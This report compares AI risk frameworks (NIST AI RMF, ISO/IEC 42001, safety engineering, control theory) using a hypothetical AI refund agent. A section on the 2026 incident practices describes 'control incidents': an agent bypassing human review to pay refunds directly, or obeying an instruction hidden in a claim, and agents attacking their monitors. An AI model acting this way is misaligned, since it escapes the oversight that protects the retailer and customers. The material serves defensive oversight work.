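# How AI safety analysis relates to the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, safety engineering and control theory

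## The four approaches and the terms they share

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, deciding how much of that harm is tolerable, and keeping the system within that limit. Organisations can draw on four bodies of work that developed largely separately: the NIST AI RMF, a voluntary framework from a US government agency; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard whose requirements an auditor can check; the analysis methods of safety engineering; and the mathematics of control theory. People in all four fields use the terms "risk", "control" and "the system", but often mean different things by them.

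### What each approach is, and what its user ends up with

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the loosest of the four. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published it in January 2023 under a mandate from Congress and is now revising it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, and it groups their work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation can adopt as much of the framework as it wants. The result is a *profile*, which the online edition, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes as an implementation of those functions for a particular setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance,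 so two retailers could run identical refund software, write profiles that accept quite different amounts of error, and both be following the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter in form. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI *management system*, which consists of the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation directs and corrects its AI work. The full text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), states these requirements with the word "shall". For example, top management shall establish an AI policy, and the organisation shall conduct internal audits at planned intervals. An outsider can check such requirements against records, so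 a company can seek a certificate, and BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the British standards body, presents the standard as certifiable. The certificate concerns the organisation, and ISO's own page for the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), contrasts the standard's approach with "looking at the details of specific AI applications".

Nobody issues safety engineering. It is a family of methods that engineers worked out in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, mostly after things had gone wrong, and its users are the people who build or approve dangerous machinery. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, break the traditional process into eight steps:

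1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system is to do.
3. Look for circumstances that could lead to harm (hazard analysis).
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the argument that all of this is enough.

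The user gets a list of hazards and the requirements that address them. An engineer who continues through step 8 also has a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Control theory is a branch of mathematics about processes that somebody steers by measuring them. Researchers prove theorems about these processes, and engineers apply the theorems to autopilots, power grids and heating systems. The engineer writes down equations for how the process changes and a rule for reacting to each measurement. The result is a proven bound, for example that a room will stay between 18 and 22 degrees provided that the heater delivers a certain power and the outside temperature never drops below a certain level. None of the other approaches here gives so firm a result, but the proof covers only what the equations describe.

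### A constructed example: refunds at a retailer

A small hypothetical example makes the four approaches easier to compare. A retailer receives 1,000 refund claims a day, and each claim goes through the same sequence of steps. The figures are round to simplify the arithmetic.

| Stage | Who or what acts | What happens | Error figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI agent | Reads the claim and proposes a refund where it finds one due | Wrongly proposes a refund on 1% of claims (10 a day) |
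| 2 | Second AI model | Screens each proposal | Misses 10% of the wrong proposals |
| 3 | Human reviewer | Approves the proposal before payment | Misses 20% of the wrong proposals that remain |
| 4 | Payment service | Pays the customer and sends a confirmation back to the agent | None given |

The description leaves out details a real retailer would want to know, such as the size of the refunds, how many honest claims the agent rejects, and whether the reviewer can see the second model's verdict.

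### Loss, hazard, boundary, risk

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, includes death and injury but also property damage, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information and a ruined reputation. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, add delayed product launches and legal entanglements. The term has to be this broad to be useful for the retailer, because a wrong refund doesn't kill anyone. The retailer's list could include paying money it does not owe, which is a loss to the retailer, and refusing an honest claim, which is a loss to the customer. The stakeholders choose which losses to list, and an analyst who starts with only the loss to the retailer has little reason to look for the loss to the customer.

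A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear plant to show why hazards and losses need separate names. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind, but they can prevent the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard also has to be a state that the system should never be in. "Aircraft in flight" can end in a crash, but it is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it is a possible cause of one. At the retailer, "a refund that nobody owes stands approved for payment" is a hazard, and "the agent misread the receipt" is a possible cause. The refund is still a hazard if the customer sends the money back and the retailer avoids a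 loss.

All of this requires a *system boundary*, the line the analyst draws between the system and its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. If the retailer draws the boundary around the AI agent alone, the reviewer is part of the surroundings and the analysis treats the reviewer's workload as fixed. Including all four stages makes the workload part of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby list too narrow a boundary among the causes of failure in complex systems. They describe the AI version of this mistake as considering the algorithm but forgetting the people and organisations around it.

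The sources differ most in how they define *risk*. NIST defines it as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and the harm can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the planet. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad. An organisation that follows the standard identifies whatever could help or hinder its AI objectives and assesses consequences for individuals and societies. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text lets the organisation adopt its own sector's definition, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards. *此安全非彼安全* (English version *Not All anquan Is the Same*; Zhao, 2026) reports that Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from intolerable risk.

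Defining risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity gives a workable common core, but it leaves open whose harm counts. If the retailer tunes its agent to turn down every doubtful claim, the retailer's risk of wrongful payment falls, while the honest customer's risk of refusal rises. Whether the change reduced risk therefore depends on whose risk is meant.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken all the measures it intends to take. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that it falls directly on end users and on the people and communities that the system affects. Under ISO/IEC 42001, designated managers approve its acceptance, though they are usually not the people who bear the consequences.

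### Two meanings of "control"

In ISO/IEC 42001, a control is a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The definition is broad, and the reference list at the back of the standard includes a written AI policy, a process for reporting concerns, and event logs. According to a note to the definition, a control may not have its intended effect. The plain name for this sense is *control measure*.

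Engineers usually use "control" in a different sense, that of *feedback control*, in which a controller gives commands to a process, receives information about what the process then did, and adjusts the next command. Leveson and Thomas use the example of air traffic control, where controllers direct aircraft to keep them apart while keeping traffic moving. The two senses overlap in places. Leveson and Thomas interpret control "broadly", and count interlocks, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as ways of controlling safety.

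Confusing the two senses of "control" causes trouble in practice. Suppose the retailer's risk register has a row that reads "wrong refunds: human review, control in place". This is true if "control" means a control measure, because the reviewer stops most of the wrong proposals that arrive. But an engineer could easily read the row as a claim that something regulates the error rate, and nothing in the refund line does. The reviewer never learns which earlier approvals were mistakes. If the agent began to make twice as many errors and the two checks kept missing the same shares of them, twice as many wrong payments would go out, and nothing would bring the number back down.

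The confusion can also happen in the other direction. The retailer might add a program that measures the queue of open claims and loosens the agent's criteria whenever the queue grows. This is standard feedback control and may keep the queue steady, but it is not a control measure against wrong refunds and could well produce more of them.

Zhao describes a close parallel in Chinese, where engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the classical usage that Bloomfield and Rushby follow, safety is about harm the system does to its environment, and security is about harm the environment does to the system. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose developers claim to have mitigated every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes the car's perception settings. Reviewers with only one word for both problems may ask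 whether the hazard analysis was complete and never ask for evidence about the signature check. Zhao argues that such errors end up in risk registers and in the assignment of responsibility. The paper supports this with reasoning and examples but doesn't count how often it happens. The same could plausibly happen with "control", because people fill in the fields that their forms provide.

### How a model can pass its tests inside an unsafe system

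The Mars Polar Lander carried sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson and Thomas, no component failed. The INCOSE slides categorise such cases as "unsafe but not unreliable", and testing the parts one at a time tends to miss them.

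Aviation provides similar evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check the system against its safety requirements. Investigators traced the accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not addressed the possible effects of a fault in a single sensor.

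AI developers do much of their testing on the model alone. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this work "upstream". Researchers ask whether a general-purpose model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever its eventual use. "Downstream" work assesses a system where it will operate, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream results do not convert easily into downstream risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only for risks that the designers defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, which does not measure how severe a failure would be and shows how often failures occur only on the prompts that the testers chose.

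One of their illustrations shows how far off this can be. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 15.2%, about seven times apart. Yu and colleagues multiply such rates by how often similar requests occur in real chat logs:

- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001
- sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009

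The gap is now about 800-fold. (The paper prints 0.0012 for the second product, but this looks like a mistake because its own inputs give 0.009.) The comparison still covers only exposure and doesn't yet include how bad each failure would be.

*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, concludes that safety does not belong to models at all. It compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, grants much of this but holds that some safeguards work best inside the model, while others belong in the system or its deployment. The reply seems right, because if the retailer's agent made fewer wrong proposals, every later stage would have fewer to catch. But a test of the agent on old claims can only measure that first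 1%, not what the reviewer does on a busy afternoon or what the agent does when a payment confirmation fails to arrive.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the stronger claim that companies can each reduce the hazards in their own component without reducing overall harm, because much of the harm arises between components. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. The broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although depleted public services and deteriorating infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The example shows that the disaster had several causes, but not that fixing the levees was a poor choice.

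If harm often arises between the parts of a system, an obvious remedy is to describe what passes between them. An *interaction model* does this by presenting a system as entities (people, teams, programs, AI agents) that act on and inform one another. Comparing such models with the four approaches is complicated because they overlap. STPA, the best-known method of this type, is part of safety engineering and takes its feedback loop from control theory, and NIST already lists interactions with other AI systems among the sources of risk. The question to test is whether a competent team that already uses the frameworks, the older failure analyses and the mathematics would find additional hazards by also drawing the interactions one by one, and whether those hazards would justify the hours spent drawing them.

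## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework works

The NIST AI RMF is a catalogue of outcomes. Each entry describes something that should be true of an organisation that manages AI risk well, for example that it has tested its system under conditions similar to those of real use. Organisations decide for themselves how to achieve these outcomes. This lets the same text serve a hospital, a bank and a retailer, but it also leaves most of the technical work to them.

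### Four functions, 72 outcomes

In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the four functions divide into 19 categories, and these divide again into 72 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Laws, the organisation's values and priorities, feedback from outsiders | Policies, assigned roles, training, an inventory of AI systems |
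| Map | 5 | 18 | Intended use, users, setting, past incidents | A description of the context and likely impacts, and a first decision on whether to go ahead |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | The risks found under Map | Test results, monitoring data, a record of what nobody can measure |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | The mapped and measured risks, the available resources | Priorities, responses, a record of the remaining risk, plans for incidents |

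Govern applies to the whole organisation and runs alongside the other three. After setting it up, most users would start with Map and go on to Measure or Manage. NIST says the functions are not a checklist, and an organisation may take them in another order and go back to Map when testing reveals something new.

Much of Measure concerns whether the system is trustworthy. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

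- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

A system has to be valid and reliable to count as trustworthy, but the characteristics of trustworthiness can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. People can measure the size of such a tradeoff, but NIST doesn't think measurement can settle which characteristic should take priority. People have to choose the metrics and threshold values for each characteristic.

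### The refund line, function by function

Under Govern, the retailer decides who is accountable for its refund agent. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about deployment risks, and Govern 3.2 calls for defined roles for the people who work with or oversee an AI system. A named executive would therefore approve the agent, and a written policy would specify what the human reviewer must check. If the second model came from a vendor and the retailer judged it high-risk, Govern 6.2 would also require a plan for handling its failures. These provisions don't specify how many proposals one reviewer can sensibly handle in an hour, although the reviewer's 20% miss rate probably depends on that workload.

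Under Map, the team describes the setting and then the possible harm. Map 1.5 reads, in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The retailer could document a tolerance of one wrong payment a week or one an hour, and either would satisfy the subcategory.

Under Map 5.1, an organization estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, using sources such as past uses, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. In the example, the likelihood of wrong payments can be calculated from the figures given. The agent makes 10 wrong proposals a day, the second model lets 1 through, and the reviewer approves 20% of those that get through, which gives 0.2 wrong payments a day, or one every five days. The example doesn't give the size of the refunds, so the magnitude can't be estimated yet.

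The larger gap in Map 5.1 is that it covers only impacts that have been "identified". Suppose the payment service pays a customer but its confirmation gets lost, and the agent proposes the same refund again. If nobody on the team thinks of this, nobody will rate its impact. NIST sensibly recommends widening the search through a diverse team and contact with outsiders, but unlike the hazard-analysis methods of safety engineering, it gives no procedure for going through a system part by part.

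Measure starts with the most significant risks. Measure 1.1 also has the team write down any risks that it will not or cannot measure. Measure 2.6 is more demanding, because the team has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". For the retailer, this means demonstrating an error rate of something like one wrong payment per 5,000 claims. Suppose auditors recheck a full day's 1,000 claims. If errors fall at random, the auditors will find no wrong payments about 82% of the time at that rate (0.9998^1000 ≈ 0.82). They would also find none about 55% of the time if the rate were three times higher, so finding none is weak evidence that the refund line meets the tolerance. The retailer could instead add known bad proposals to the reviewer's queue and count how many get through. Measure 2.6 doesn't specify which of these designs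 to use or how large the sample should be.

Measure 3.3 adds a process for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal. Honest customers whose claims the agent rejected would presumably use it, but customers who received money they weren't owed have little reason to. The retailer would therefore get decent data on wrongly rejected claims and almost none on wrongly paid ones.

Manage turns the findings into decisions. Manage 1.3 lists four possible responses to a risk, and the retailer could use any of them:

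- mitigate it, by capping the refunds that the agent may propose
- transfer it, by buying insurance
- avoid it, by keeping expensive goods away from the agent
- accept it

Under Manage 1.4, the organisation then documents the risk that remains for end users and for anyone who acquires the system. Under Manage 2.4, somebody must have the means and the responsibility to switch off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. Combined with the monitoring in Measure 2.4, this could give the refund line a person who watches the error rate and can act on it, which it currently lacks. The retailer would still have to choose what to monitor, what level should trigger a shutdown, and how fast the shutdown has to happen.

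### Profiles

NIST distinguishes several kinds of profile. A *use-case profile* applies the functions to one application, such as hiring. A *cross-sectoral profile* covers a technology or activity that many sectors share, such as large language models. *Temporal profiles* describe either how an organisation manages AI risk today (a current profile) or what it wants to achieve (a target profile). The retailer's current profile would note that the reviewer never learns which approvals were mistakes. Its target profile might include a weekly report to the reviewer on audited refunds. Comparing the two profiles shows the retailer what it needs to change. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

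NIST also writes profiles itself. It released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and other content. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the profile as covering twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggesting more than 200 actions, each tied to one of the four functions. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note, or plan, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The finished profile is meant to point infrastructure operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI.

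The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is more detailed than NIST's. A partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from over 100 financial institutions, finished it in February 2026. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, it keeps NIST's four functions and places 230 controls (control measures, in the terms used here) under them. A questionnaire helps a bank assess how far it has adopted AI, and a reference guide gives examples of "effective evidence" that a control is in place. Under NIST's Measure 2.10, for example, an organisation should examine and document privacy risk. The financial version adds, among other things, procedures for tracking whether people have consented to the use of their data, and an auditor can check whether such procedures exist. Like NIST's framework, it is voluntary. The sample controls in the briefing mostly require policies and procedures,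 and none sets a numerical limit on risk.

### Why NIST leaves so much open

From the start of the project, NIST wanted a framework that was "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and would work for any AI technology. The framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance because, in NIST's view, the acceptable level of risk depends on the application, the law and the organisation's priorities, and will change over time. It does not prescribe metrics because, as NIST points out, experts do not yet agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and people can game or oversimplify a metric once they rely on it.

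NIST makes one partial exception. It says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage that risk. Examples include systems that are already causing severe harm or that pose catastrophic risks. The exception is partial because the organisation still has to recognise that the risk is unacceptable.

In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they praised its "common language", argued that a voluntary, non-prescriptive approach works across jurisdictions, and mentioned companies that had "invested heavily in implementing it". That investment is a fair reason to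 avoid needless upheaval, but it doesn't show whether AI systems became safer as a result.

The critics want more substance. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, call the AI RMF a strong foundation but propose six improvements drawn from nuclear safety. They cite research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that organisations could comply with formal procedures while overlooking knowledge that was uncomfortable to them. In response, they would have NIST:

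- describe how to document active engagement with safety problems, beyond mere compliance
- give guidance on avoiding this kind of "strategic overlooking"
- define roles that prevent over-reliance on automated decisions about risk
- supply detailed templates for governance practices
- require a record of risk tradeoffs and the reasons for them
- require diverse expertise and the views of stakeholders

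This claim rests on an analogy between industries. Kierans and colleagues do not show that companies using the AI RMF have fallen into the Fukushima pattern, but the framework would do little to stop a company that did. For example, a retailer could fill in every subcategory without checking whether its reviewer reads the proposals.

NIST's defence is stronger for not setting risk tolerances than for not explaining methods. It would make no sense to apply the same error limit to refund agents and medical devices. But NIST could explain how to choose a tolerance, or how to design an audit that can detect rare errors, without dictating the number. NIST seems to accept this in part, conceding that the framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. The top priorities in the roadmap it published alongside the framework include guidance on tradeoffs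 and methods for developing reasonable tolerances.

In August 2026, NIST published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a four-stage method by which organisations build evaluations to suit their own objectives. NIST (2026) took comments until 6 October and asked, among other things, which kinds of testing the method fails to cover. If the method works, it would help organisations decide how to measure their AI systems, but it would not set a limit on how many wrong payments the retailer should accept.

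### The revision, as of December 2026

AI RMF 1.0 is still the current version. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a draft revision.

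These instructions do not change the four functions. The most obvious target is the category Govern 3, which names workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Deleting the whole category would also remove Govern 3.1's recommendation that decisions be informed by people of different disciplines, experience and expertise, as well as different demographics. A varied team is one of the few aids the framework offers for finding hazards, since NIST provides no procedure for doing so. NIST could keep the recommendation by rewording it. It is less clear whether the instructions apply to Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training models but does not mention climate change.

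The revised framework would be version 1.1 if NIST considers the changes minor and 2.0 if it considers them major. Separately from the Action Plan, NIST had already promised to review the framework by 2028, with formal input from the AI community.

### The October 2026 practices for incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued much more specific advice on a narrower problem. Its title refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which US agencies now write instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs them to use the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents. The term therefore doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. For instance, NIST (2026) used it in November to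 announce a draft report that classifies attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The central term, *control incident*, means an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A *near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

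Suppose the refund agent discovers that it can call the payment service directly, and pays out a large batch of refunds without the reviewer's approval. If nobody told it to, that is a control incident under the agencies' definition, which gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If a customer instead hides an instruction in a claim and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident, even though the money leaves the account in the same way. If the agent misreads a receipt, it has made an ordinary error within its task.

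The ten practices fall into five stages. The examples in the table draw on the agencies' text and the summary in National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Give an agent access only to what its task needs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs and monitoring processes |
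| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence; 6. Shutting down the activity | Pause similar agents as well as the one at fault |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new safeguards would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify third parties whose systems the agent compromised on its way to another target |

The structure comes from cybersecurity. The agencies build on two NIST documents, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and the incident response guide SP 800-61r3, and print the matching Framework codes beside many of the steps. Limiting an agent's access, for example, is the security principle of least privilege. Some of the advice differs from cybersecurity practice because the source of a control incident is the AI system itself, rather than somebody attacking a system. The agencies advise operators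 to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the program that monitors it. After an incident during training, they also advise recovering in a way that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

For the events they cover, the practices add some detail missing from the AI RMF. Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have a way to deactivate a system. The practices add that the operator should test the shutdown mechanism before restarting and preserve the logs needed to reconstruct what happened. An action has to be "significant" to count as an incident, but the agencies list severity scores as future work and ask each organisation to set its own in the meantime.

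MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. The plan came from a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. For a refund agent that can issue payments in seconds, a shutdown procedure that starts with an email to a manager may well be too slow.

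### Legal weight in the United States

Companies have no general federal duty to follow the AI RMF, but a state can attach legal consequences to the framework, as Colorado did. Dhiman reports that the state's original AI Act, SB 24-205, recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused party has to prove and which can defeat a claim even if the accuser has the facts right. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on the original provision.

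The framework might also matter in ordinary negligence cases, where a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force in these cases, because US courts judge care by reasonable practice and not just by what is common in an industry. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

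The case supports part of the argument. It shows that a company that ignored cheap, well-known precautions could be found negligent even if its competitors ignored them too. It doesn't show that a court would treat the AI RMF as the measure of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues also use the more cautious phrase "potential legal weight", which seems more accurate. The framework's open-endedness limits its usefulness to both sides in a lawsuit. A customer suing the retailer could point to a missing shutdown mechanism under Manage 2.4, but not to a maximum error rate that the retailer had exceeded, because the framework sets none. The retailer could produce a documented tolerance but would still have to justify the number it chose.

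Lawyers writing in National Law Review similarly expect the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. This is plausible, particularly since the practices are more concrete than the AI RMF, but it is a forecast published within weeks of the practices.

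### Does adopting the framework reduce harm?

No published study appears to compare harm before and after an organisation adopts the AI RMF, or between organisations that use it and similar ones that do not. NIST did not claim to have such evidence in 2023. It described evaluations of the framework's effectiveness as future work, encouraged users to check whether their risk management had improved, and put measurement and case studies on its roadmap. It expects users to benefit mostly from better processes, clearer documentation and greater awareness. These could well reduce harm, but a company can have all of them and still make harmful mistakes, such as paying the wrong customers.

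A single organisation, such as the retailer, could get some evidence of whether the changes in its target profile help, at fairly low cost. It could record wrong payments and wrongly refused claims for some months, make the changes, and keep counting. With only one wrong payment every five days, a difference could take a long time to show. Researchers studying many companies would first have to decide what counts as adopting the AI RMF, because it has no certificate and a company can say it uses the framework whether it has taken up five subcategories or all 72.

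## How ISO/IEC 42001 works and what its certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves less room for loose claims than the AI RMF, because a company that wants a certificate has to show an auditor that it meets every requirement in the standard's main clauses. These requirements cover how the company manages its AI systems, but the company decides how well those systems have to perform.

### A shared structure and a cycle

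ISO's management standards, including those for quality (ISO 9001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and AI (ISO/IEC 42001), use the same clause numbers and titles and much of the same text. A company that already audits its information security can therefore extend its audit programme, document rules and management meetings to AI.

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Managers usually read them as a repeating cycle known as plan-do-check-act:

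| Step | Clauses | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 to 7 | Sets the scope, policy, roles and objectives, decides how to assess and treat risks, and provides staff and resources |
| Do | 8 | Carries out the assessments and puts the chosen measures into operation |
| Check | 9 | Monitors results, audits itself and reviews the system at the top level |
| Act | 10 | Corrects what went wrong and deals with the causes |

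The retailer sets the scope under clause 4.3, and this choice affects everything that follows. The scope could include all four stages of the retailer's refund line, or only the AI agent and the team that runs it. If the retailer leaves out the payment service, a lost payment confirmation may never come up in an audit.

### Assessing and treating risk

The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Under clause 6.1.2 it then identifies its AI risks, assesses the consequences and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood of each, and compares the results with the criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". The retailer would be unlikely to meet this requirement if it rated the reviewer's mistakes "medium" on a hunch one year and counted them the next.

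Clause 6.1.2 doesn't prescribe a technique for finding risks, and the introduction in the Bureau of Indian Standards text leaves such processes to the organisation. As with the AI RMF, the retailer could therefore do everything required and still miss the lost payment confirmation. ISO/IEC 23894, a companion standard from 2023, offers more help. Dhiman describes it as adapting ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. It contains guidance, so a company cannot fail an audit for ignoring it.

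Clause 6.1.4 adds an *impact assessment*, which covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies through its intended use or foreseeable misuse. The retailer's assessment should cover honest customers whose claims are rejected. The guidance suggests looking at fairness, financial consequences and accessibility, and at the needs of groups such as elderly people. The retailer might check, for example, whether the agent rejects more claims from customers who struggle to photograph a receipt. It must then use the results in its risk assessment. Clause 6.1.4 does not limit the requirement to systems with high potential impact, although Dhiman does. Another companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to carry out these assessments.

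Clause 6.1.3 covers *risk treatment*, which means deciding what to do about each risk. The organisation chooses its control measures, compares them with a reference list in Annex A to check for omissions, and writes a treatment plan for management to approve.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 control measures in nine areas.

| Area | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
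| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Define who is responsible for what |
| Resources | 5 | Document the tools and people the system depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess potential effects on individuals |
| System life cycle | 9 | Monitor the system in operation |
| Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts |
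| Use | 3 | Keep to the system's intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities between the parties |

An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 and can add measures of its own, but it must produce a *statement of applicability*, which lists the measures it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. For example, a retailer that buys its agent ready-made and trains nothing could leave out the measure on managing development data, but it would have to give that reason in the statement. An auditor can then tell that the omission was deliberate and challenge the reason.

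Annex B gives more technical guidance on each measure. For testing, it suggests a plan that evaluates the components and the whole system and includes acceptable error rates. For human oversight, it suggests reviewers with the authority and training to override the AI system. The organisation has to consider this guidance but doesn't have to justify in its statement which parts it followed. The retailer could therefore adopt the measure on testing, write a test plan without an acceptable error rate for the reviewer, and still conform.

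### One risk, from the register to the auditor

Suppose the retailer can accept one wrong payment every ten days, or 0.1 a day. The refund line currently produces 0.2 a day, so the risk is unacceptable and needs treatment. The retailer chooses to cut the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 10%, which would reduce wrong payments to 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a day.

To do this, it has to measure the miss rate. Each week it mixes 50 known bad proposals into the reviewer's queue, blocks payment of any that the reviewer approves, and afterwards shows the reviewer which ones they missed. The reviewer should miss about ten of the 50 at a miss rate of 20%, and about five at 10%. The Annex B guidance on monitoring mentions this kind of test, where an organisation introduces erroneous data under controlled conditions.

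| Clause | What the retailer does | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 | Enters "reviewer approves a refund that nobody owes", at 0.2 a day against a limit of 0.1 | The risk register, the criteria and the calculation |
| 6.1.3 | Chooses the weekly test and names a person to run it | The treatment plan and a manager's approval |
| 6.1.3 and Annex A | Includes the measure on operation and monitoring | The statement of applicability |
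| 8.3 | Runs the test | The weekly results |
| 9.1 | Compares the miss rate with the 10% target | The monthly figures |
| 10.2 | Investigates when the rate is too high | The record of causes and corrections |

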